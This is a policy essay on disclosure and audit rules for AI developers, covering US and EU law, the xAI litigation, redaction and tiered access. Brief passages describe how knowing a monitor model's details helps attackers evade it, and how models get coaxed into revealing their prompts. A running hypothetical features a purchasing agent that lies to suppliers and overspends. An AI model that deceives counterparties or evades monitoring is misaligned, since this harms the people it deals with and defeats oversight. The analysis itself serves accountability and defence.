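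Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires a yearly outside audit. The requirement starts in 2028 and includes a redacted report for the public. Under Europe's Code of Practice, outside evaluators should generally test models that pose systemic risk, but the detailed results go to the AI Office.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers the same companies sooner, without legal force. President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page document on 29 September 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it sets out four layers of control:

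- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups.

The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

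On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed that by 31 December 2026 each company would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, so a company could meet the December requirement on auditing by signing a contract with an auditor.

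The next date is 31 January 2027, when the companies are to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. These standards cover the companies' own safeguards, such as those that monitor a model's alignment, not the auditors. Each company will also "aim" to have its board committee review compliance by the same date.

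The commitments reported so far do not require companies to publish audit results. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and the public may learn only that each company has hired an auditor. Desai objects that the Accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise under very different scrutiny. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and could settle these points themselves. If a company announced a favourable result, SB 53's limited ban on misleading statements might apply.

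### New York City's hiring tools

Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of automated tools that employers use to make or substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions. An independent auditor must have checked the tool within the past year, and the employer must post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates. Penalties are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

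Auditors must calculate the share of each group that the tool selects, then divide it by the highest share for any group. If a tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.8. Auditors must do this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The city sets no minimum ratio, and the audit need not cover age, disability or whether the tool picks good employees. An employer can sometimes rely on data pooled from other users of the same tool, and the posted figures may then reveal little about its own hiring.

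Wright, Muenster and colleagues tested compliance in *Null Compliance* (2024) by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from only 18 employers (4.6%) and the required notices from 13.

An employer with no published audit report may not use such a tool, may use one that it considers exempt, or may be breaking the law, so these figures do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues call this ambiguous state "null compliance". The city's rules require an audit only if the tool's output replaces human judgement or outweighs every other factor, and each employer decides for itself whether that is so.

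In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller's office reported that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. Among the same companies, the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about automated hiring tools to the city's information line did not reach the right department.

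An applicant can hardly complain about software she doesn't know an employer is using, and the supplier with the false quotation has much the same problem. An audit duty for agents would work better if companies that considered themselves exempt had to declare it, because publishing neither an audit nor a declaration would then at least be evidence of a violation.

### Large platforms in the European Union

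The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has produced far more substantial public reports. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor examines whether the company has met each of its duties, such as assessing the risks its service creates and handling complaints about illegal content, and gives an opinion on each of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".

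The company must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, along with an account of how it has responded to the recommendations. It may remove confidential information and details that could weaken security, but regulators receive the complete version. The European Commission publishes a list of the companies that must have these audits, so anyone can check whether a report is missing. New York's hiring law has no equivalent list.

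Under the DSA's independence rules, an auditor must not have sold the company related non-audit services in the previous year, may not serve the same company for more than ten years in a row, and may not accept a fee that depends on the result. The company still chooses its auditor. EY carried out the first DSA audits of Google's and Meta's services and also audits both groups' financial accounts.

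The first DSA audit reports appeared in late 2024. Readers could see the auditors' opinions on individual duties, including negative ones, along with the auditors' methods and the companies' replies. But Daniel Holznagel, a German judge, argues in *Shortcomings of the First DSA Audits* (2025) that auditors deferred too much to the platforms' own definitions of compliance. Some auditors also gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, where readers had most reason to want an independent view.

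Auditors can easily check a duty with a clear test, such as publishing the right contact details. They have to use judgement to decide whether a platform has adequately reduced the risk to teenagers, or whether an AI developer has adequately reduced the risk of deception. Unless a regulator defines "adequate", they will probably use the company's definition. The DSA reports suggest that a law can make companies publish detailed audits, but that publishing them cannot make up for a vague standard.

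### Too few auditors, and no agreed standard

The main practical objection is that nobody is ready to carry out audits at scale. Brundage and colleagues concede that frontier AI auditing as they define it does not yet exist, and that standards are at an early stage. Few people have the necessary skills. Desai notes that technical evaluators understand how models behave, while assurance professionals know how to assess controls and evidence, and neither skill automatically qualifies someone to do a full audit. If the law required audits too soon, firms that make only superficial checks could end up doing them.

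Brundage and colleagues reply that less demanding audits are already possible, and that a lead auditor can hire specialists for the parts it can't do. They propose accrediting auditors under a supervisory body modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. Automation could reduce the cost of repeated checks. They also warn that if only some companies pay for audits, the more responsible ones bear a cost their competitors avoid, which is an argument for including every company.

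A later start date would give the audit market time to grow. Illinois allowed about a year and a half between passing its law and the first year of audits, and California's draft would have allowed more than four years. Auditors are unlikely to train many people for work that no customer has to buy, so a legislature that waits for enough auditors before passing a law could wait indefinitely.

Auditors need common tests to compare companies, but they don't need an industry-wide standard to check whether a company followed its own published framework, because the company's promises are the standard. This works badly if the promises are vague, although reporting that a promise was too vague to check would still be useful to readers.

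The shortage of auditors is a much stronger objection to auditing every agent builder than to auditing the largest developers. A dozen model developers might need a dozen audit teams, while thousands of builders would need thousands of audits, and a firm of thirty people could not afford months of outside scrutiny. Desai argues that the work should match the risk and remain affordable for smaller companies. An outside tester could run the purchasing agent through a fixed set of negotiations and payment requests, then publish how often the agent lied or overspent.

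## Can a government compel disclosure of trade secrets?

A company has no general right to withhold information that the law requires it to publish just because the information is a trade secret. In the United States, however, a government may have to compensate a company if it destroys a genuine trade secret, and it must justify forcing a company to speak. xAI has used both arguments to challenge AB 2013, California's law on training data summaries. No court has issued a final decision in the case.

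### What a rival could learn

In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI claims trade secret protection for the sources of its datasets, their sizes, and its methods of cleaning and refining them. It says it guards this information by having employees sign confidentiality agreements and by giving them access only to the datasets they need, and only while a project lasts.

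Sources of training data are valuable because developers look for material that their competitors lack. In xAI's example of legal data, many developers would collect judgments from the courts' websites, but one might also use Justia, a free legal website, or assemble briefs on common legal questions. The selection may be secret even if every document in it is public, and US courts have held that a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret.

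The proportion of training data from each source can matter as much as the sources themselves. In *DoReMi* (2023), Xie and colleagues changed only these proportions and reached the same accuracy with 2.6 times fewer training steps. A rival that knew good proportions could skip the experiments needed to find them.

A partial list would help competitors less. xAI predicts that they would immediately acquire any sources they were missing, which is plausible for data that is for sale. If the builder of the shop's purchasing agent named a wholesaler whose price archive it had licensed, a competitor could contact the wholesaler the same day. But if the builder disclosed that it had trained the agent on its own customers' negotiations, a competitor would learn that such records are useful without getting the records themselves.

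AB 2013 does not require developers to publish some of the most valuable facts.

| Fact | Does AB 2013 require it? | How much do outsiders already know? |
|---|---|---|
| Types of data | Yes | A good deal: Meta, OpenAI and xAI all report the same six types of source in the EU |
| Names of sources | Yes, the sources or owners | Some: Common Crawl and licensing deals in the press, but few lists of websites |
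| Size | Yes, in ranges | Mostly wide bands |
| Mixture | No | Little about recent commercial models |
| Cleaning | Whether the developer did it and why, but not how | Mostly the methods of open developers |
| Practice environments and graders | Unclear | Very little |

Developers used to publish more about their training data. In 2023 Meta disclosed the full mix for its first Llama model, including 67% from Common Crawl and 4.5% from books. Authors who sued Meta for copyright infringement then cited its description of the books. Fear of such lawsuits is another reason developers keep training data secret, but trade secret law exists to protect companies from competitors, not from people whose work they may have copied.

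xAI has also weakened its own claim. Whatever it has since published in its EU summary for Grok 4.5 is no longer secret for that model. But the summary names no individual websites or public datasets, so xAI can still argue that its list of sources is a secret.

### From complaint to appeal

xAI sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. In its complaint it called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The next day it posted a short summary that, by its own account, reveals no trade secrets. On 16 January it asked the federal district court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop California from enforcing the law while the case continued. (Davis Wright Tremaine, the law firm that has published notes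 on the state frontier AI laws, represents xAI.)

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026, but he agreed that xAI could sue before California had taken any action against it. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that the judge considered the threat of enforcement credible because xAI had complied only in part and wanted to disclose nothing more, while California would not rule out enforcing the law.

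To get the injunction, xAI had to show that it was likely to win the case. Bernal found that it had not done so on any of its three constitutional claims, but he did not rule that AB 2013 is constitutional. The headline of a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), goes further than the order it quotes. Bernal wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning its free speech claim, which is less than a likelihood.

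xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California and its supporters filed their replies in July, and the court heard argument on 18 November. It had published no decision by 28 November, Popular AI reports. If xAI wins this appeal, California will have to pause enforcement against the company, but the law will stand until the courts decide the whole case.

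### Is California taking xAI's property?

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. The Supreme Court applied this rule to trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto, a chemical company, had given test data to the Environmental Protection Agency in order to sell pesticides. The agency could use the data to assess competitors' products and could disclose some of it to the public. The Court held that trade secrets are property, and that disclosure destroys them because the owner can no longer keep others out. But Monsanto's right to compensation depended on what the law had led it to expect when it submitted the data:

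- **Before October 1972**, the law did not promise confidentiality, so disclosure took nothing from Monsanto.
- **From October 1972 to September 1978**, a statute explicitly promised to keep trade secrets confidential, so disclosure would be a taking.
- **After September 1978**, Monsanto knew in advance that the agency could disclose the data and submitted it anyway in return for permission to sell, so disclosure was not a taking.

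xAI's position is not quite like any of these, because xAI never gave its data to a regulator. The company argues that it invested in reliance on state and federal trade secret law from early 2023, months before a legislator introduced AB 2013 in January 2024. But those laws never promised that a state would not require disclosure. In Monsanto's case, the Court refused to treat a general ban on leaks by federal officials as such a promise.

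xAI has a stronger argument about Grok-1 and Grok-2, which it released before the governor signed AB 2013 in September 2024, than about Grok-3 and Grok-4, which it released in 2025, when it knew what the law would require. xAI could reply that Monsanto received a special permission in exchange for its data, while anyone may sell software without such permission. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from raisin growers in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), and distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous products. Courts have not decided which of the two precedents fits AI models better.

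xAI also makes a bolder argument, that compulsory disclosure is automatically a taking because it removes the owner's right to exclude others. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in 2021, when it held that California could not make farms admit union organisers without paying. Otherwise courts weigh the owner's financial loss, its reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action.

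The Ninth Circuit's 2025 *Stolfi* decision concerned an Oregon law that makes drug manufacturers explain their prices. The court rejected the automatic rule for trade secrets. It also rejected the industry's claim under the balancing test, because companies in a highly regulated market should expect more regulation. California adopted this reasoning against xAI. *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) quotes the state's argument that although generative AI is new, xAI "should have expected that it would face increased regulatory scrutiny".

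This reply works less well for AI than for drugs, because governments have regulated medicines for decades but had passed few rules on generative AI by 2023. xAI argues that no trade secret is safe if companies must expect any disclosure rule that a legislature might one day pass. Oregon's law also protects secrets better than AB 2013, which has no procedure for claiming confidentiality. According to PYMNTS, Oregon can publish trade secrets only if it finds that doing so is in the public interest. SB 53 would be easier to defend than AB 2013 because it lets companies redact trade secrets.

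Bernal did not have to settle any of this, because xAI had not shown that it had a trade secret. A company must describe its secret precisely enough to distinguish it from general knowledge in the field. xAI instead relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, he wrote in a passage quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). According to PPC Land, xAI conceded in its complaint that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, and it did not allege that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive.

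xAI can repair this later in the case. Bernal accepted that datasets might be trade secrets, and a company can describe a secret to a judge in a sealed document. xAI also points out that courts in copyright cases have ordered lawyers to keep OpenAI's training data confidential. But such orders protect the data itself during a lawsuit. They do not establish that a one-page description of the data would be a trade secret.

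The best precedent for xAI is *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which the federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law on cigarette ingredients. The law required tobacco companies to report the additives in each brand, in order of quantity, and allowed the state to publish the lists. The court thought publication would make the recipes much easier to copy. The case helps xAI only if AB 2013 requires a comparably detailed list.

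The drug industry has asked the Supreme Court to review *Stolfi* and decide whether companies in highly regulated industries can have any reasonable expectations about their trade secrets. SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day* lists the petition as pending. In June 2026 the Court asked for the federal government's opinion on whether to hear the case, according to Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*. A ruling for the industry would remove California's main reply to xAI's takings claim.

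### Is California compelling speech?

The First Amendment protects the right of people and companies not to speak, and that right covers facts as well as opinions. How hard a disclosure law is to defend depends largely on which of three tests a court applies.

| Test | Usual subject | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Laws that dictate what someone says | The law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Few laws pass. |
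| Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* (1980) | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. |
| The *Zauderer* test (1985) | Factual and uncontroversial information about a product or service | The requirement is reasonably related to the government's interest, and is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome. |

Zauderer was a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to add that they might still owe court costs. It reasoned that the Constitution protects advertising mainly because it informs consumers, so a lawyer has little constitutional interest in withholding a fact they need.

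xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, arguing that California is dictating the content of its speech. It says commercial speech covers only offers to do business, such as advertisements, and that a company staying silent about its data is not making one. xAI also argues that the law favours certain viewpoints, because it exempts security, aviation and defence systems and because its supporters hoped it would expose biased data. Finally, it argues that buyers care how a model performs and would learn more from test results than from a list of inputs.

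California calls the summaries "classic commercial speech" because they help consumers compare models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

**The Knight First Amendment Institute**, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, supports California. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises the brief it filed on 22 July. The Institute argues that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that help accurate information about products reach the public, and that xAI has not shown that AB 2013 unduly burdens its speech. Stephany Kim, a lawyer on the brief, said in a Knight Institute statement that AI companies "shouldn't also be the ones deciding what the public gets to know".

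Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny. Under *Stolfi*, speech that proposes no sale can still be commercial if it gives actual or potential customers information about a sale. He found that the disclosures AB 2013 requires probably meet that description. For instance, before relying on a model for medical questions, a buyer might want to know whether its developer trained it on medical data. The remark about biased data came from a trade union federation that supported the bill, and Bernal found nothing in the statute intended to control what models say.

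He considered the *Zauderer* test but thought the Supreme Court had mostly limited it to misleading advertisements. *Zauderer* is the more lenient of the two tests, though PPC Land calls it the stricter. Several groups want the Ninth Circuit to apply it anyway. S.T.O.P., which campaigns against surveillance, compares the summaries to the ingredient list on food. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit applied the test outside advertising when it upheld a Berkeley rule requiring phone shops to tell customers about radiation guidelines.

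xAI could still win under intermediate scrutiny. Bernal thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use information about training data, but he wrote that evidence might yet show that high-level summaries have little value for important decisions. The summaries that companies have filed so far support that argument because they tell a buyer so little. California will find it hard to prove that the law helps consumers if a vague page is enough to comply, but if the law requires much more, it will be easier for xAI to argue that the burden is excessive and that its secrets are at risk.

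xAI's broader objection is that the Ninth Circuit's definition of commercial speech has no limit. Shoppers might like to know how many hours junior bankers at Goldman Sachs work, it told the Supreme Court in the Oregon case, or how Hermès chooses who may buy its handbags. The courts do have a partial answer, which is that consumer curiosity alone does not justify a law. But xAI is right that almost any fact about a product could affect somebody's decision to buy it, so a state should have to explain which decisions a disclosure would improve.

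### How much detail does a "high-level summary" need?

A law is unconstitutionally vague if an ordinary reader can't tell what it requires, or if it leaves officials free to enforce it as they please. xAI complained that it could not know whether its summary should be "100 words or 100 pages". AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point", and its list of twelve topics is a minimum, so a company that covered all twelve might still have left something out. The law also refers in one place to data used to "train" a model and in another to data used to "develop" it.

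Bernal replied that the phrase "high-level summary" may be unclear on its own, but the list of topics explains it. xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint and appeared to understand it. He put off deciding how "training" differs from "development" until the court had evidence of how the industry uses the words.

Read literally, the statute seems to require a short answer on each topic, with estimates for figures that keep changing. A yes or no is probably enough for topics that begin with "whether", such as whether the developer bought or licensed its data. The sources and purpose of each dataset need a description, and a developer could claim to comply with either a sentence or a catalogue.

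California could resolve much of the dispute by publishing guidance. If the Attorney General announced that categories of source are enough, xAI would have little reason to fear for its trade secrets, but the disclosures would do little to help the illustrator looking for her saucepan drawing. If he required named sources, developers would know what to disclose, and the courts could decide whether those names are property.

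### Could the same arguments defeat other disclosures?

*xAI v. Bonta* concerns only training data, so the following is analysis rather than settled law. The table sorts disclosures about behaviour, legal constraints and audits by how a court might view their contents.

| Disclosure | Closer to a product fact | Closer to opinion | Possible trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model spec | The text the developer already uses; which instructions take priority | Answers to questions the state has chosen, such as what counts as political bias | Few in the spec; more in a builder's system prompt |
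| Legal-design disclosure | Which laws the agent follows and where; whether software blocks certain payments | Which laws are too unjust to obey | Methods of detecting violations |
| Audit summary | Who examined which version; 6 false statements in 1,500 negotiations | Whether safeguards are "adequate"; how likely a catastrophe is | Test methods and unpublished results |

The counts and dates in an audit summary look most like neutral facts. As with a car's fuel consumption figure, the supplier could report them without agreeing with anyone's views. Most of a legal-design disclosure is similar. "The agent follows French law" describes how the builder made its product, even if someone had to use judgement to decide whether it does.

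A model spec is harder to classify because it contains values. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled against a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and extremism. The court applied strict scrutiny because it saw the law as forcing companies to take positions on controversial subjects. A law that required developers to publish the spec they already use would be safer from a legal challenge than one that made them explain their policy on a list of sensitive topics. The RISE Act would be safer still, since it offers legal protection to developers that publish voluntarily.

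Compulsory predictions of risk are the most open to legal challenge. In another 2024 case, the Ninth Circuit objected to a California law that required websites to assess how their services might harm children. In November 2026 the court let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked compulsory reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. By the same logic, a requirement to count an agent's false statements would be easier to defend than a requirement to assess whether the agent could cause a disaster. SB 53 could therefore be open to challenge, because its transparency reports include assessments of catastrophic risk, although companies may struggle to argue that the public has no compelling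 interest in avoiding catastrophes.

A statement that the law requires a company to make can be true and still carry a judgement. The federal appeals court in Washington struck down a rule that made companies state that their products had not been found free of "conflict minerals", because it made them confess to a moral fault. A state could probably require the purchasing agent's builder to publish the agent's six false statements, but a requirement to label the agent "deceptive" would be harder to defend. As Lawfare notes, drafting choices in such rules matter more than many policymakers assume.

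### The European approach

The EU's AI Act balances public disclosure against trade secrecy. According to its recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, the public summary of training data should be broad in scope rather than technically detailed, and should take account of trade secrets. Officials who receive confidential documents under the Act must protect them. The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets also allows laws that require disclosure in the public interest. A developer in Europe is therefore unlikely to avoid the whole duty to disclose by claiming a trade secret, and will usually argue about how much detail it must provide.

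When disclosure conflicts with trade secrecy, a court or regulator can examine the secret privately. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract because of an automated credit score. She asked how the scoring company had reached that score, and the company claimed trade secrecy. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the company must give the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much she may see. The Court also ruled out national laws that always put trade secrets first.

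Critics fear that exceptions for trade secrets can leave little of the duty to disclose. Frank Pasquale argued in *The Black Box Society* (2015) that companies use trade secrecy to keep their algorithms from public scrutiny. The European summaries give some support to this concern. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic left out the domain names that the template requires, and readers couldn't tell whether they did so to protect a secret, avoid lawsuits or save effort.

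The woman in the credit score case could take her dispute to a court, but no comparable body checks what a developer leaves out of its summary unless the AI Office asks. To remedy this, the office could require developers to give it the missing names with a reason for withholding each group, and could order publication where the reason was poor. EU data protection law already applies a similar principle when people ask to see their own data. A company may take its trade secrets into account, but it may not use them to refuse all information.

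## What is too dangerous to publish, and who could still see it?

Developers have a stronger argument for secrecy when disclosure would help criminals or hostile states than when it would help competitors, because a government can compensate a company for a lost trade secret but can't take back a published method of attack. This argument applies to only some of the information that a disclosure duty might cover. For example, an attacker gains little from learning that the shop's purchasing agent lies in 0.4% of negotiations.

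### Four ways publication can do harm

**Disclosure can help people avoid safeguards.** *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a chapter of a course on AI and European data protection law, gives the example of a university that uses an algorithm to catch cheats. A student who knew how the algorithm worked might find a way round it. Public authorities often cite the same risk when they refuse to explain how they detect fraud. The purchasing agent's builder has a similar reason to withhold exactly which invoices trigger a fraud check, but not whether the agent checks invoices at all.

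**Publication can expose flaws before anyone has fixed them.** If a researcher finds a flaw that lets strangers redirect an agent's payments, publishing it immediately would endanger every shop that uses the agent. A delay usually solves this. Current best practice is to wait 30 days after a patch becomes available before publishing the technical details, according to *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) by the software security firm Trail of Bits. That gives users time to install the patch. A flaw in a model may take much longer to fix than an ordinary software flaw, because the developer may have to retrain the model. In the meantime, the builder could warn its customers and limit what the agent can do.

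**Disclosure can reveal dangerous capabilities in usable detail.** A test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon may produce working instructions. Readers need to know the conclusion and how confident the testers are, but they don't need the transcript. No patch will make the instructions harmless, so the developer may have to keep them secret for many years.

**Publishing the tests can spoil them.** If the builder published all 1,500 of its simulated negotiations, a later model might train on them. An auditor could instead keep the current questions private, describe what they cover, and publish old ones after replacing them.

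### Should a good defence survive publication?

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learned everything about it except the key. Computer security experts now apply this principle widely, because designs tend to leak and a key is much easier to replace than a design. Outsiders who study a published design also find mistakes that its makers missed.

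The principle works well for the parts of an agent that are ordinary software. The builder can publish that the agent can't spend more than €2,000 without the shop's approval, and even how the software enforces the limit, because knowing this doesn't let anyone raise it. An agent that signs its requests to websites only needs to keep its cryptographic key secret. A payment check that would stop working once people understood it is probably badly designed.

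Publishing how a safeguard works is riskier when the safeguard is something a model has learned, such as a reluctance to deceive people, or is a second model that monitors for suspicious messages. Neither has a secret key that would still protect it once the details were public. Each works on most inputs but fails on some, and nobody has a complete list of the failures. Someone who knew how the builder had trained the monitor, and where it had failed before, could find new failures faster than the builder could correct them. Keeping these details secret can slow attackers down. But attackers can also experiment on any agent that is open to the public, so customers should not trust a safeguard just because its details are secret.

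A system prompt may contain some information that is safe to publish, such as an instruction never to invent a rival offer, and some that is not, such as a list of phrases that trigger a fraud check. xAI has published Grok's prompts since 2025, so at least one large developer considers the risk acceptable for a chatbot. Builders should keep passwords and account details out of even unpublished prompts, because users sometimes get a model to reveal its instructions.

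### The cryptography announcement

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had already told the US government. They withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

| Audience | What it learned | How it learned |
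|---|---|---|
| US government | The weaknesses; the companies also consulted it on what to disclose and when | From the companies, before the public |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | Enough to call the discovery "new" and "valid" | From its US partner, through classified channels |
| Operators of the most sensitive US networks | That they should "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption, designed to resist quantum computers | National Security Agency (NSA) notice, 2 December |
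| Public | That the weaknesses are mathematical, do not affect the official US post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat | Statements by the agencies and companies, 2–5 December |

Outsiders could check almost none of this. They had to rely on the word of two competing companies and two governments, which is better than relying on one company's. But *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the British agency had heard about the discovery from the Americans, and that its chief technology officer referred questions about who had made it to the NSA. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) notes that nobody had publicly explained whether the flaws weakened the affected systems or broke them completely.

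Anthropic had handled earlier findings differently. In July it publicly described attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code against a weaker version of HAWK and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is harder to check because it only speeds up an attack, and even a computer-checked proof needs an expert to confirm that it proves the right statement.

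The lack of detail in December caused problems. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption (The Korea Herald, 2026, *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'*). The same day, the NSA and two other US bodies jointly said that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Both statements can be true, but *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was. Bitcoin fell sharply, shares in cybersecurity companies rose, and people speculated online that banks might be days from disaster.

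The companies were probably right to withhold their methods, since replacing encryption across the internet takes years. It is harder to say whether they should have named the algorithms. With the names, organisations could have replaced the weak algorithms first, but attackers, who also have capable AI models, would have known where to look.

Independent reviewers with confidential access could have told the public whether the affected systems were weakened or broken, without the method being published. Suitable reviewers include members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, such as Dan Boneh of Stanford and Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT. Several prominent cryptographers formed the group in late November to advise on how to disclose such discoveries (Wheatley, 2026, *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation about AI's ability*). The companies' statement mentions no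 outside reviewer.

SB 53 probably didn't require the announcement, because the models were unreleased and the discoveries had harmed nobody. At most, the companies might have had to mention the discoveries in the confidential summaries they send to the state about risks from internal use.

### Redaction under SB 53

California leaves the first decision about what to hide to the developer. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) permits redactions to published documents where they are necessary for any of these purposes:

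- to protect the developer's trade secrets;
- to protect its cybersecurity;
- to protect public safety;
- to protect US national security;
- to comply with federal or state law.

The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the concerns behind the redaction allow, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. For example, a developer might write, "We have removed two paragraphs on the signals our monitor uses, because attackers could use them to avoid detection." The statute doesn't clearly rule out writing only "Removed for security", which would give readers too little information to judge whether the redaction was justified.

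No official has to approve a redaction in advance, and SB 53 does not expressly give the Attorney General access to the hidden text. He could probably get it by subpoena during an investigation. He could also sue a large developer for failing to publish a compliant document, and a judge would then decide whether the redaction was necessary. But he would have to choose which redactions to challenge without having read the hidden text.

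The vetoed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have avoided this difficulty by giving the Attorney General access to the unredacted safety protocol. Developers would have had to keep the unredacted protocol for as long as the model was available, plus five years. Under SB 53, a developer could lawfully delete the unredacted version of a document while people still use the model it describes.

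Martinez (2025) points out that the right to redact covers only published documents. Developers therefore depend on the state to protect what they file confidentially. These filings are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services must ensure that only staff with a specific need can see reports on internal use. It may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to security and trade secrets.

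Martinez also notes that developers often license information from other companies under confidentiality agreements. Such an agreement is not itself a ground for redaction, and the trade secret ground refers to the developer's own secrets. A developer may therefore need contracts that allow the disclosures the law requires.

### Confidential filing with the EU AI Office

In Europe, the AI Office can demand documents that the public never sees. Margoni and King (2026) describe a system that publishes information essential to public accountability and shares sensitive information confidentially with narrower audiences. Under Article 78 of the AI Act, the Commission, national authorities and anyone else applying the Act must protect trade secrets and source code, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The European Commission's *Recital 167* adds public and national security to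 the interests they should protect.

Californians can see that a developer has removed a passage and can dispute the developer's reason, but the state may never have read the passage. In the EU, the AI Office can read the whole document, but the public may not know it exists. A better law would give the regulator the full text and the public a redacted version with reasons for the redactions.

A post on the Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies too much. Regulators have to show that disclosure is "strictly necessary", a standard the Act does not define, while a company often only has to assert that information is confidential. The post appeared a year before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, so it criticises the text of the law rather than the office's record. The office could prove the critics wrong by rejecting weak confidentiality claims.

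### Who could see what

The table shows one way to apply tiered disclosure to a widely used agent. Every audience would also see whatever the public sees.

| Item | Public | Vetted researchers | Auditor | Regulator | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Rules on honesty, spending and approval | Full text, in confidence | Full text, and evidence that it is in use | Full text on request | Customers need the rules; other details may help attackers or rivals |
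| Monitoring | What it covers in general; how often it fails | Supervised tests of the monitor | Exact rules and known failures | Known failures; exact rules on request | Exact rules help people avoid detection |
| Incidents | What happened, the harm and the remedy, once a fix exists | Logs without personal data | Full logs | Prompt report, even before a fix | An early public account could help others repeat the attack |
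| Data sources | Main sources and dates | Samples; searches for particular works | Full list and access to the data | Full list, with reasons for withholding any names | The objections are mostly commercial |
| Tests of ordinary conduct | Failure rates, number of cases and conditions | Transcripts | Everything | Everything on request | A failure rate gives an attacker very little |
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | Conclusion, confidence and who checked it | Methods, for cleared specialists | Full results | Full results, shared with security agencies | Transcripts may contain usable instructions |
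| Test questions | Topics and retired examples | Larger retired sets | Current questions | Power to order a new test | Developers could train on published questions |

The supplier in the shop's case would get most of what it wanted from the public column, including how often the agent lies.
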